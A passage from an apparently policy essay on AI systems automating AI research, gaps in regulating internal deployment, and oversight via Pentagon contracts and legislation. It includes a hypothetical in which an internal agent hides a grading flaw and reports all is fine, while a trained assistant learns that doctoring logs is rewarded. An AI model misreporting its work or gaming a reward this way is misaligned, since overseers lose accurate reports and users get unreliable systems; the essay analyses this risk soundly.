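where L is labor, K is computing power for experiments and a is the importance of labor. If K stays the same, speeding up discovery by a factor g requires g^(1/a) times as much labor. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power matter equally, so a is one half and the answer is g squared, or between four and nine times. Because the easy ideas run out faster at a higher pace, she raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

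The result depends heavily on a. If g is 2.5, the required labor is about 16 times the old level when a is one-third, 6 times when it is one-half, and 4 times when it is two-thirds. The staff figure is only an impression, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But all of these figures mean that AI now does a large part of the work of building AI, which customers can't see.

Suppose a developer has an internal agent write the program that grades a new planning assistant during training. The program contains an error that gives full marks for a doctored log if the cargo arrives on time. The agent notices the error after thousands of training runs, but fixing it would delay the project, so the agent reports that everything is fine. The assistant has learned that editing the log is rewarded. If the Pentagon stages a double booking, it may catch the assistant but not the agent, because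 the agent never left the company, where it is already working on the next model.

Late testing makes this worse. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, military tests start at least three months after the model began influencing its successors. At twice the old pace, developers make as much progress in those three months as they used to make in six. By the time the Pentagon rejected the model, the developer might already have used it to build most of the replacement.

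Other rules have the same gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces it to product regulation, in which duties begin when a product enters the market. It also points out that internal use doesn't produce the observable signals that outside use does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use "appears absent" and warned that companies may hold back their best models for competitive advantage. That would weaken the Pentagon's position further, because a purchasing condition has no effect on a model that isn't for sale.

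A contract could still address part of the problem. Ordinary purchasing rules mostly let sellers of commercial products do their own checks during production, but officials negotiating an OTA could require the developer to disclose which parts of a model's training were written or graded by AI agents, keep records that those agents can't edit, and let cleared evaluators inspect those records. The evaluators could read trade secrets without publishing them, which would meet much of Anthropic's concern about helping competitors.

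Even then, the Pentagon would see only the work that led to the model it bought, and it would have to persuade a company to open its most sensitive research in exchange for a small contract. It has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes this route much harder with the developer that outsiders have studied most closely. Congress doesn't need a sale to demand evidence, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic to see all of it.

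The need for some kind of outside check has become more pressing. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

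Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to deal with this through legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Such a law could apply to a developer whether or not it sold to the military, and could cover a model as soon as its training ended.

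As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. Two weeks is long enough to run 30,000 short automated trials on a new model, but METR needed eleven weeks to assess how AI was affecting one company's research. The wait is also an experiment that Anthropic can end, and it doesn't bind any other developer.
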